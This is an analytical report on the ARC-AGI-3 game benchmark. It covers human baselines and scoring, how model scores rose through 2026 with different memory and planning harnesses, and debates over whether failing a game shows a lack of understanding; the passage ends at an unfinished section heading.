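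The data also give a rough idea of an average person's score. In ls20, 6 of the 13 players completed all seven levels, two completed five, one completed two, and four completed one at most. Even if all 13 had matched the baseline on every level they finished, the ceiling would have limited their average score to about 56%. LessWrong forum user momom2 estimated from the technical report's graphs that people average between 40% and 80% across the benchmark, and the ls20 figures fit that range.

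A similar gap appeared with the foundation's older puzzles. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on public puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but a model that scored 60% would not necessarily be worse than an ordinary player.

The baseline has become easier to match. At launch, it was the second-best human result on each level. In April 2026, the foundation replaced this with the median, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players. It also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that an otherwise excellent player could still get a perfect score despite one slow level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the "upper median", the third-fastest of four or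 five players. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on the last level of a hard game it is the result of a typical finisher rather than a typical player.

### The preview, where random play beat a language model

The foundation tested the format in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games, and held a competition for agents. The best entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels of the hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It was a small neural network, not a language model, and it learned which actions change the picture so it could stop clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing. In the game vc33, it clicked almost 350 times without effect before it began to learn. It took 255,964 actions over the three hidden games.

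The best entry built around a language model used GPT-4.1 to write code for exploring the games, and completed five levels. Rudakov and colleagues found that an agent choosing moves at random completed six levels of the same games when allowed about as many actions per game. Their own program, which used no learning and no language model, recorded every state it had visited and headed for the nearest untried action. It completed a median of 16 levels when allowed many more actions per game.

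The language model did better than its level count alone suggests. It scored 8.04% for efficiency, above the 6.71% of the second-placed entry, which completed 13 levels but took about nine times as many actions. The foundation concluded that some preview games were too easy to beat by trying everything, and made the later ones more resistant to random play. It also changed the scoring, so the preview's 12.58% cannot be compared directly with the scores at launch.

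### The launch results

For its official scores, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each model's whole reply carried over to the next turn, so the model could leave notes for itself.

No model reached 1%, but published figures differ. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* uses numbers from the original March report, which the foundation revised in April.

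| Model | Original report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The revised figures are preferable because they appear alongside the current scoring rules. Those rules use an easier baseline and a higher cap, which explains why most scores rose. Neither change can lower a score, so something else must have differed between the two tables to make GPT-5.4's score fall, perhaps the model's settings or the versions of the games. With scores this low, the order of the models means little.

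Different kinds of play can produce a score of 0.50%. In a six-level game, matching people on the first level earns 1 / 21 of the points, or 4.8%. Opus 4.6 would therefore have averaged 0.50% if it had matched people on the first level in about one game out of ten and completed nothing else, or if it had completed only the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as people. The foundation had to read the models' reasoning to find out what they were doing.

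### 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examined 160 runs on the public games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings. It identified three recurring errors.

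In two games, Opus 4.7 learned what its actions did but not how to use them to reach the goal. In cd82, the player has to copy a small picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it. In cn04, it discovered that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but then pursued the wrong kind of overlap and a measure of progress that did not exist.

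The foundation calls this the most common error. With the crank in James's dungeon, models failed to connect an action with its effect, but in cd82 Opus 4.7 had made both connections. It did not know the goal, which models are told in James's game but not in ARC-AGI-3.

**Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models compared the games to *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Sokoban*, *Pong* and many others, then used up actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model as suggesting that "the central object might be the ball". The effect of pressing the up and down arrows should have counted against this idea, since a *Breakout* paddle moves only sideways.

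Knowing the genre helps a model in a text adventure, but relying on familiar genres misleads it in games designed to be unfamiliar. Comparing one of these games to *Breakout* would do little harm as a first guess, but it caused problems when a model kept choosing actions as if it were playing *Breakout*.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes. By then the model had turned its belief into a rule that it should click on each target to fill it, and it got no further.

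Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59. The game has seven levels, so the scoring formula implies a human baseline of about 28 actions on the first one. Opus 4.7 therefore needed not many more actions than a typical person, even though its theory of the game was false. In ar25, it understood by its fourth step that one object mirrored the movements of another, but its score of 0.15% implies that it took more than four times as many actions as people to finish the first level. Efficiency on one level is evidently a poor measure of how well a player understands it.

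In the second level of ar25, Opus 4.7 found the new mechanic, a mirror line that the player can move, at step 227, but then abandoned it for imaginary rules about punching holes. According to the foundation, Opus 4.7 tends to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 tends not to commit to any. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirroring in ar25, but kept considering other games instead of acting on it.

The foundation does not count the errors, so these examples are more convincing than any claim about how common the errors are. GPT-5.5's normal runs did not reveal its reasoning, so its examples come from separate runs with a prompt that asked it to explain itself. It may have played differently in the runs that produced its score. There is no matching study of people's mistakes. In ka59, five of the ten people got no further than Opus 4.7, and three of those five did not finish the first level. The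 other five completed at least five levels, which neither model came close to doing.

### Objections to the scoring and the input

momom2 argues that the formula guarantees high scores for people and punishes models for being even slightly worse. Squaring is certainly severe. A model that finishes every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, less than one that matches the baseline on three levels out of six and never finishes a game. The foundation's reason for squaring is that a linear formula would give 50% for taking twice as many actions, which it considers too generous. This is a judgment about what to reward, and anyone reading a middling score also needs to know how many levels the model completed.

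The models scored low at launch mainly because they completed so few levels, not because of the square. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human median on a level, so no completed level took more than five times the baseline. Removing the square could therefore have multiplied a score by five at most, and Opus 4.6 would still have scored no more than 2.5%.

momom2 also objects that the score cannot measure better-than-human play. The caps do hide most of it, which is why ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports separately that this later model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

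The cut-off at five times the human median exists to save money, since testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The technical report calls its effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4% of its points. But a model that runs out of actions on the first level also loses the chance to play the rest. Suppose a model needed six times the baseline to learn the rules on the first level of a six-level game, then matched people on the other five. It would score 95% without the cut-off and 0 with it. The errors in ka59 and ar25 make such a recovery seem unlikely for the models of early 2026, but the foundation would have to let some runs continue to confirm this.

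The format of the game is harder to judge. People saw a coloured picture, while a model receives each frame as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, according to *Sensi* (2026), a paper about another agent for these games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* maintains that people and models received identical information. Even if so, the same information can be much harder to use in one form than in another, as the mazes in *SpatialBench* showed. Onoda and colleagues found that an average of 98.8% of the cells in a public game stay the same from one frame to the next, so a model has to find about 50 altered numbers among 4,096 to detect a change that a person sees at a glance.

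Giving models a picture instead of numbers might not have helped, since models have often played worse from pictures than from text. The foundation itself defends the format using results from a Duke University harness, which let a model run Python code to search and transform its record of the game. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0.0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both times. The foundation infers that the format was not what held models back, and that a harness built for some games does not generalize to others.

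Neither inference is secure. Code can instantly find the changed cells in a grid of numbers, so the harness may have succeeded on tr87 because it removed a difficulty with the format. The Duke researchers had also designed the harness around ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the other public games, so its success on tr87 is an example of a harness carrying over to a new game. The failure on bp35 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one in seven people finished that game.

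## ARC-AGI-3: how scores rose during 2026

In the spring of 2026, no model reached 1% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them with one harness and 99.9% with another. Many of the scores developers announced in between came from the 25 public games, which are easier and which anyone can study while building a harness. In July, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones with ARC Prize's official harness.

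### Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before it replies with an action. When OpenAI looked into the 7.8% score, it found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier actions and any brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them.

A model playing in the three-room house might pull the lever, see nothing change and guess that the lever controls the door in the study. It types "go south-east" to check. If the harness then discards its reasoning, the model arrives in the study with a record of both commands but not of why it went there. It has to notice that the door is open, recall that it was shut and work out the connection to the lever again. With *retained reasoning*, the guess is still in the conversation when the model sees the door. In OpenAI's software,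 the harness retains reasoning by passing back the identifier of the previous response, which restores that response's reasoning to the conversation.

The official harness also used *rolling truncation*, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames. Claude Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59. At that pace, a model would begin to lose its record of the first level soon after reaching the second, where it still needs what it learned.

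*Compaction* replaces the long history with a summary, from which play continues. A summary can keep the sentence "each pull switches the study door" after the record of the pulls is gone. It can also omit or misstate something, as summaries by weaker models did in *Messenger*, so compaction helps only a model that can identify what it will need later.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

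OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the threefold gain. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the software it recommends. But neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the gain is hard to attribute to hints about how to play them.

### Schema, and rules written as programs

Other developers changed much more than the memory. *Schema* describes a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program. For the lever in the three-room house, the rule might be:

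```
if room == "kitchen" and action == "pull lever":
    door_open = not door_open
```

At each step, the program *P* takes the current observation *oₜ*, the action *aₜ* and its own internal record *zₜ*, and predicts the next observation:

(*ôₜ₊₁*, *zₜ₊₁*) = *P*(*zₜ*, *oₜ*, *aₜ*).

The internal record holds what the player cannot currently see, such as whether the door is open while the player stands in the hall.

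The harness then replays the whole history through the program and lists every step where the program's prediction differs from what the game showed. If the model had written "the lever opens the door", the list would include the step where the door was shut after two pulls. The model revises the program until the list is empty. Each revision has to fit the old observations as well as the new one, so the model can't fix one rule by breaking another. An empty list doesn't prove that the program is right, since different programs may fit the same history.

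Once the program fits, the harness can search inside it for a plan. A breadth-first search, for example, tries every action in the simulation, then every sequence of two actions, and so on until it reaches the goal. In the house it would find the four-move solution. Simulated moves do not count towards the score, so Schema can use a large amount of computing to keep the number of counted moves small.

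Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. On the third level of ls20, a program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness dropped the rest of the plan and reported the mismatch to the model, which had to add a rule about colour.

The table shows scores on the 25 public games. The middle column gives the same models' scores in their makers' ordinary coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which let a model keep notes and run code. In ARC Prize's basic harness, the four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

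| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Much of the improvement over the basic harness therefore came from tools not designed for these games. Schema added another 34 to 41 points. With Schema, Fable 5 completed every game and beat the human baseline in each, using 57% as many actions as the baseline across all 183 levels.

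According to a forum post by westurner, Schema's developers reported 99% "using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5" when they first announced it in July. The later paper reports 86.1% for Opus 4.8 alone, which is the better guide to how the harness performs with that model.

### Which parts of Schema mattered

The paper also removed Schema's parts one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

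| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

The biggest loss came from removing the check that stops a plan after a wrong prediction. On the second level of ls20, the model assumed it could reuse the refuelling stations. Without the check, it continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the check came after the plan had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 had behaved similarly in ka59, where it kept acting on a false rule about clicking. The check is a simple remedy, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting the error.

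The version with prose did slightly better than the one that had a program but ignored failed predictions. The six-point difference over ten games could be chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that writing code is enough by itself.

In the other comparisons, models took fewer actions when they could use a program to search for a solution. On the fifth level of cn04, the player must move and rotate pieces so that their connectors meet, while one of the pieces grows. The model with prose rules repeatedly reconsidered how connectors work and took 1,219 actions. With a program, it listed the arrangements that satisfied the rules and finished in 279. On the fifth level of ls20, a model with an accurate program but no search worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full harness.

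*Schema*'s results on MazeBench are important because a harness built around public games might fit only those games. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 gems, where the player has to discover how lifts, springs and other devices work. GPT-6 Astra found 30 gems in 20,673 actions with Schema, and 23 in Codex. With Schema, the model learned in one room that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the conversation at least 20 times, the model used that rule to plan a 38-move route through a different ice maze, and every move went as predicted.

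Schema's advantage was smaller on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 with a basic harness. At medium effort, it won 19 with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. A strong model apparently depends less on the harness when its reasoning effort is high enough.

### AVO, and other ways to reach 100%

By the end of July, several teams had reached about 99% on the public games. The table gives some of the scores listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Developers report these scores themselves, and ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

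| Harness | Date | Public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| Continual Harness | 18 June | 20.5% | $774 |
| OPINE-World | 1 July | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

These harnesses did not all use the same model, so the table does not rank the harnesses themselves. Karten and colleagues had used Continual Harness to play *Pokémon* before it was applied to games with hidden rules. The last four harnesses in the table all test a model's rules against the game in some way. In *Tycho* (2026), the agent also decides when to build, repair or bypass a program, and the harness keeps the program's simulated states out of the record of what happened in the game.

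The chipmaker NVIDIA got the same result without requiring a program of the rules. Its agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), was first used to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. AVO keeps its memory between conversations, and a supervisor can redirect the main agent when it stalls or fails repeatedly. NVIDIA connected AVO to the ARC-AGI-3 games without describing their rules or goals. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 100% on the public set, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions.

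AVO received every frame as a 64 × 64 grid of text, with no pictures. Such a grid is awkward for a person to read, but a 2026 model with good tools played perfectly from it. Another harness, VISTA, mainly showed pictures to Opus 5 and also completed all 183 levels, in 7,542 actions.

In ARC Prize's own test, Opus 5 scored about 30%. The subtitle of NVIDIA's post describes a rise "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but NVIDIA warns in the post against attributing the difference to AVO. The two tests used different reasoning settings and set-ups, and NVIDIA did not measure what the memory or the supervisor added. The comparison with VISTA has the same weakness, since the two harnesses differ in how they handle memory as well as in what the model sees.

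A cheaper approach keeps the full history in a file and lets the model search it. Strands Agents, whose harness works this way, cites research in which a harness with such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores. For many of these games, looking up what happened may therefore be nearly as useful as having a program that explains it.

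### GPT-6 Astra, tested twice

On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which harness developers cannot study. It tested the model with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these were compaction and a form of retained reasoning that ARC Prize calls "opaque" because the harness can pass the reasoning back but cannot read it.

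| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With more reasoning, Astra solved the games in fewer actions, so the tests required fewer calls to the model and cost ARC Prize less. Reasoning effort also greatly affected the score in the Standard harness but barely affected it in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because Astra had to reconstruct much of its understanding at every move in the Standard harness, so its score depended on how much it could work out each time.

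The most surprising result is from the adapter run with reasoning switched off, in which Astra still scored 96.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). That run should have produced little private reasoning to retain, so the way the adapter handles the history may matter more than OpenAI's emphasis on lost reasoning suggests. Running the adapter with compaction but without retained reasoning would show whether it does.

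Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably in the Provider Adapter runs, since a model that did so well could not score as low as 62.7%. The people were also new to the games, so Astra both learned the rules in fewer trials than they did and carried out its plans efficiently.

Astra also wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the state and plan its moves. For the three-room house, such a notation might describe the lever as "K + pull → flip D", where K is the kitchen and D is the door. Schema had required earlier models to write their rules as runnable code. Astra did something similar in harnesses that did not require it, but nothing outside the model checked its rules against the history.

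### How much was the model, and how much the harness

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin notes that these scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

But the headline of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction. Changing the model while keeping the Standard harness added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. With memory settings much like Astra's, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so better memory alone was not enough to make it play like Astra.

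Besides saving moves, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness and ran about 3.66 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both solved. The 55 semi-private games would give 220 combinations at four effort levels alone. The adapter must have solved nearly all of them to score as it did, so the Standard harness evidently left many games unfinished.

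### The offline competition

The ARC Prize competition runs entries on the hidden games without internet access and on limited hardware, which rules out models such as Astra. According to ARC Prize, the leader at the end of June was "The Duck" by the company Tufa Labs. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, and played by writing Python in a session that stayed open throughout the game. Its harness dropped the oldest messages, much as the official one did, but the model could store what it had learned in Python variables.

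Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. The third-placed entry, "forge", could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. Its author also reported that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the competition leaderboard. This is a reason for caution about any public-set score of 99% or 100% that nobody has repeated on hidden games.

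By the autumn, entrants were fitting much larger models into the same limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. To run the model on a single graphics card for nine hours, the system removed some parts of it and stored others at three bits per number. The agent tested its guesses with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which remained available when the conversation grew too long. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the 25 public games.

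*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, based on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. No one won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. Even so, an open model on modest hardware scored higher in December than Astra did with the Standard harness in September, although the two scores come from separate contests and the open model used tools that the Standard harness does not allow.

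### Scores in December

Faisal also gives the latest official scores for the leading commercial models.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% in ARC Prize's own tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in July.

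ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and aims to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a player to create a new idea instead of applying known ones.

### Which number measures the model?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal harness because it wants the benchmark to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that went into a system built for the task. According to The Decoder, the foundation believes a future general AI should not need outside help with something new. In April, when official scores were still below 1%, the foundation itself entered a "Human Intelligence Harness" on the community leaderboard, described as having "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". It scored 95.3% on the public games, but such a score is weak evidence of how a model would cope with a game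 the harness's designers had never seen.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone must always choose what the model can see and remember. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that removes these features therefore tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter.

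The foundation's objection is strong against tools that people designed after studying the games, but much weaker against compaction and retained reasoning, which contain no hints about any game. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's side, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next and what they had seen in earlier levels.

Comparing companies is harder because each one designs its own adapter, and a difference between two Provider Adapter scores may come from the adapters. Outside testers also cannot read the reasoning that an adapter preserves, so they cannot easily tell which remembered information made the difference. The Standard harness avoids both problems, but it lowers scores more for models that rely on private reasoning than for models that write good notes. Gemini 4 Argon lost 47.7 points in it, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost 29.7.

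Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and models that lacked it did worse in *Pokémon* as a result. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with notes alone. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows it to report both kinds of score, which is sensible as long as anyone who quotes a score names the harness. The Standard score is currently more informative for comparing new models, because the other kind has already reached 97.5% and 100%, leaving almost no room for better models to stand out.

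## Whether failing a game shows a lack of understanding

When a language model loses a game that people find easy, observers tend to explain it in one of two ways. Some conclude that the model has no usable world model, meaning no representation of the game accurate enough to plan with. Others conclude that it lacked something else, such as memory, a readable display or enough moves.

### Two arguments from the same score

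The *no-model argument* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A player with a usable world model of an easy game would do about as well as an ordinary person.
2. The language model does far worse.
3. Therefore it has no usable world model of the game.

The *missing-condition argument* starts from the same score:

1. Winning takes a world model and several other things, including memory, a readable display and enough moves.
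2. The test left out at least one of those other things.
3. Therefore the failure does not show that the model has no world model.

Both arguments are valid, so the dispute is about their premises. The first premise of the no-model argument holds only if nothing else prevents the player from winning. Someone who knows everything about the three-room house will still lose if the harness stops the game after three actions, because the shortest solution takes four.

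A player that lacks something it needs to win, such as memory, may also lack a world model, so the missing condition may not be why it failed. To show that it was, a tester has to supply the condition and see whether the player then wins. The help must not contain the answer, since telling the player what a lever does would let it win even without a world model.

Cognitive Resonance's *Agentic AI gets lost* reports ten runs of ChatGPT's agent mode on the game *Zork*. The best score was 40 out of 350 points, and the writer found no sign of a world model in the agent's valid but aimless moves. But pop-up advertisements kept interrupting the agent on the web page where it played, and nobody tested the same agent without them, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the interruptions and how much from a lack of understanding.

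Alberto took the other side in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but it usually worked out a game's mechanics and lost later, while planning or carrying out a plan. Alberto concluded that reaching 50% would take a better harness, not more intelligence. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled with OpenAI's memory settings, which partly supports this conclusion. But the same post quotes ARC Prize's finding that Sol could not combine what it had learned into a plan when the chain of inference grew long. Combining facts is part of reasoning, so better memory might not fix that.

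### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long faced this problem with infants and animals, and they address it by distinguishing *competence* from *performance*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested on that knowledge. Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where a fluent speaker who knows the grammar can still lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

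Babies evidently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys for some reason other than ignorance of gravity, perhaps poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated without support, the babies stared longer at the floating ones.

A fairer test can also confirm that a failure reflects a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

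Firestone draws three guidelines from studies of image-recognition systems, and each has a counterpart in games:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can fool a machine while people notice nothing. When researchers made the machine view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool it also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. In a game, a tester could let a model see only as much of the screen as a person can take in at once.
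- **Give people machine limits.** One system labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the system's own labels tended to agree with it. In ARC-AGI-3, people could play from grids of numbers and lose their notes after every move.
- **Fit the task to each player.** Researchers reward rats with water and children with stickers. In a game, a person could see a picture and a model could read text, as long as both contained the same information.

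Firestone also describes a machine failure that holds up under such scrutiny. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People need about six examples to learn one such problem, but the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Neither the pictures nor the choice of two answers seemed to favour people. Firestone limits this conclusion to networks of that design.

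Testers also have to determine separately for each model whether failing a game shows a lack of understanding. In *Sokoban*, for example, a text table of the board helped o4-mini but not GPT-4o.

### Shortcuts, and skill that comes from practice

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries more about tests that machines pass. A system can learn a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers on a test but has little to do with the concept the test is supposed to measure. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Mitchell, mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and stopped when he saw the questioner relax at the right number.

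Researchers can detect a shortcut by changing something that would not matter to anyone who understood the task. For the horse Clever Hans, the change was to use a questioner who did not know the answer and so could not give it away. If a model's score drops sharply after such a change, the earlier score came from something narrower than understanding. *Playing With AI* applies this idea to *Zork* and takes the models' repeated failed actions as a sign of pattern matching.

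A study from Mitchell's own group complicates the no-model argument. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule they used. With text input, the best models matched people's accuracy, but more of their rules relied on superficial features than people's did. With pictures, accuracy fell sharply, yet models often stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the puzzles with text and understated it with pictures.

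In March 2026, Mitchell said in an interview (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*) that dealing with novelty takes something like a collection of world models, and that language models did not yet have that capacity. By August, Mitchell was describing AI as an "alien intelligence" that researchers should study with methods developed for babies and animals. Firestone recommends the same methods, so their positions are closer than they may sound. Both interviews came before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

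François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Two players may be equally good at a game even though one needed ten rounds to learn it and the other needed a million. A developer with enough data can train a system to be skilled at almost any fixed task. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet argued that large-scale training had stopped improving true generalisation and called for tests of how well systems infer rules and explore unfamiliar environments.

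ARC-AGI-3 was such a test, and in September 2026 ARC Prize wrote that Astra had met its standard of efficiently building causal world models without instructions. The post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not artificial general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

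### Replies to the sceptics

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance one-sidedly, readily suspecting that a model succeeded without competence but seldom asking whether it failed despite having it. To avoid disputes about whether machines "know" anything, they define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions.

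They call the first form of the bias *auxiliary oversight*, which means attributing a failure to a lack of the tested ability when something else caused it. The table lists their three kinds of cause alongside similar cases from games.

| Cause of failure | Millière and Rathkopf's example | Similar case in a game |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant demand of the task | A model has to state which sentence is grammatical, though the probabilities it gives the sentences already favour the right one | Claude Opus 4.8 plays far worse when it types commands as plain text than when it sends them through a tool |
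| Too little computation | A student fails a problem without pen and paper | A model has to choose a move without reasoning first |
| Interference from another process | Memorised sums disrupt a network's general method for addition | A half-remembered *Zork* walkthrough leads a model into a loop |

The match is weakest in the last row because researchers found the memorised sums by examining the network itself, while the explanation of the *Zork* loops is based only on records of play.

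It is not always clear which demands are irrelevant, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues reported that language models did as well as people on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, and that models did this badly without software to help.

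Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes. By that standard, counting could be a separate weakness. People also have to count in the shuffled version, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. In ARC-AGI-3, discarding a model's reasoning after every move removes information it would normally use, so a failure that disappears when the harness keeps the reasoning was at least partly auxiliary. Misidentifying a game's goal when the whole record is available is different, because working out the goal is part of what the benchmark measures.

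The philosophers also criticise *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine that solves a problem differently from people has not really solved it. A machine that uses a general method for adding numbers is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that relies on a table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on any sum outside the table. This answers sceptics who object only that machines work differently from people, but it does not answer Mitchell's point about shortcuts, because a shortcut, unlike a general method, fails in new cases.

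Human scores can mislead too. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The claim that people score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 can lead to this mistake, because most human attempts at the public games failed. The first premise of the no-model argument compares the model with an ordinary person, so a tester needs to know how well ordinary people play.

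### A board inside a network

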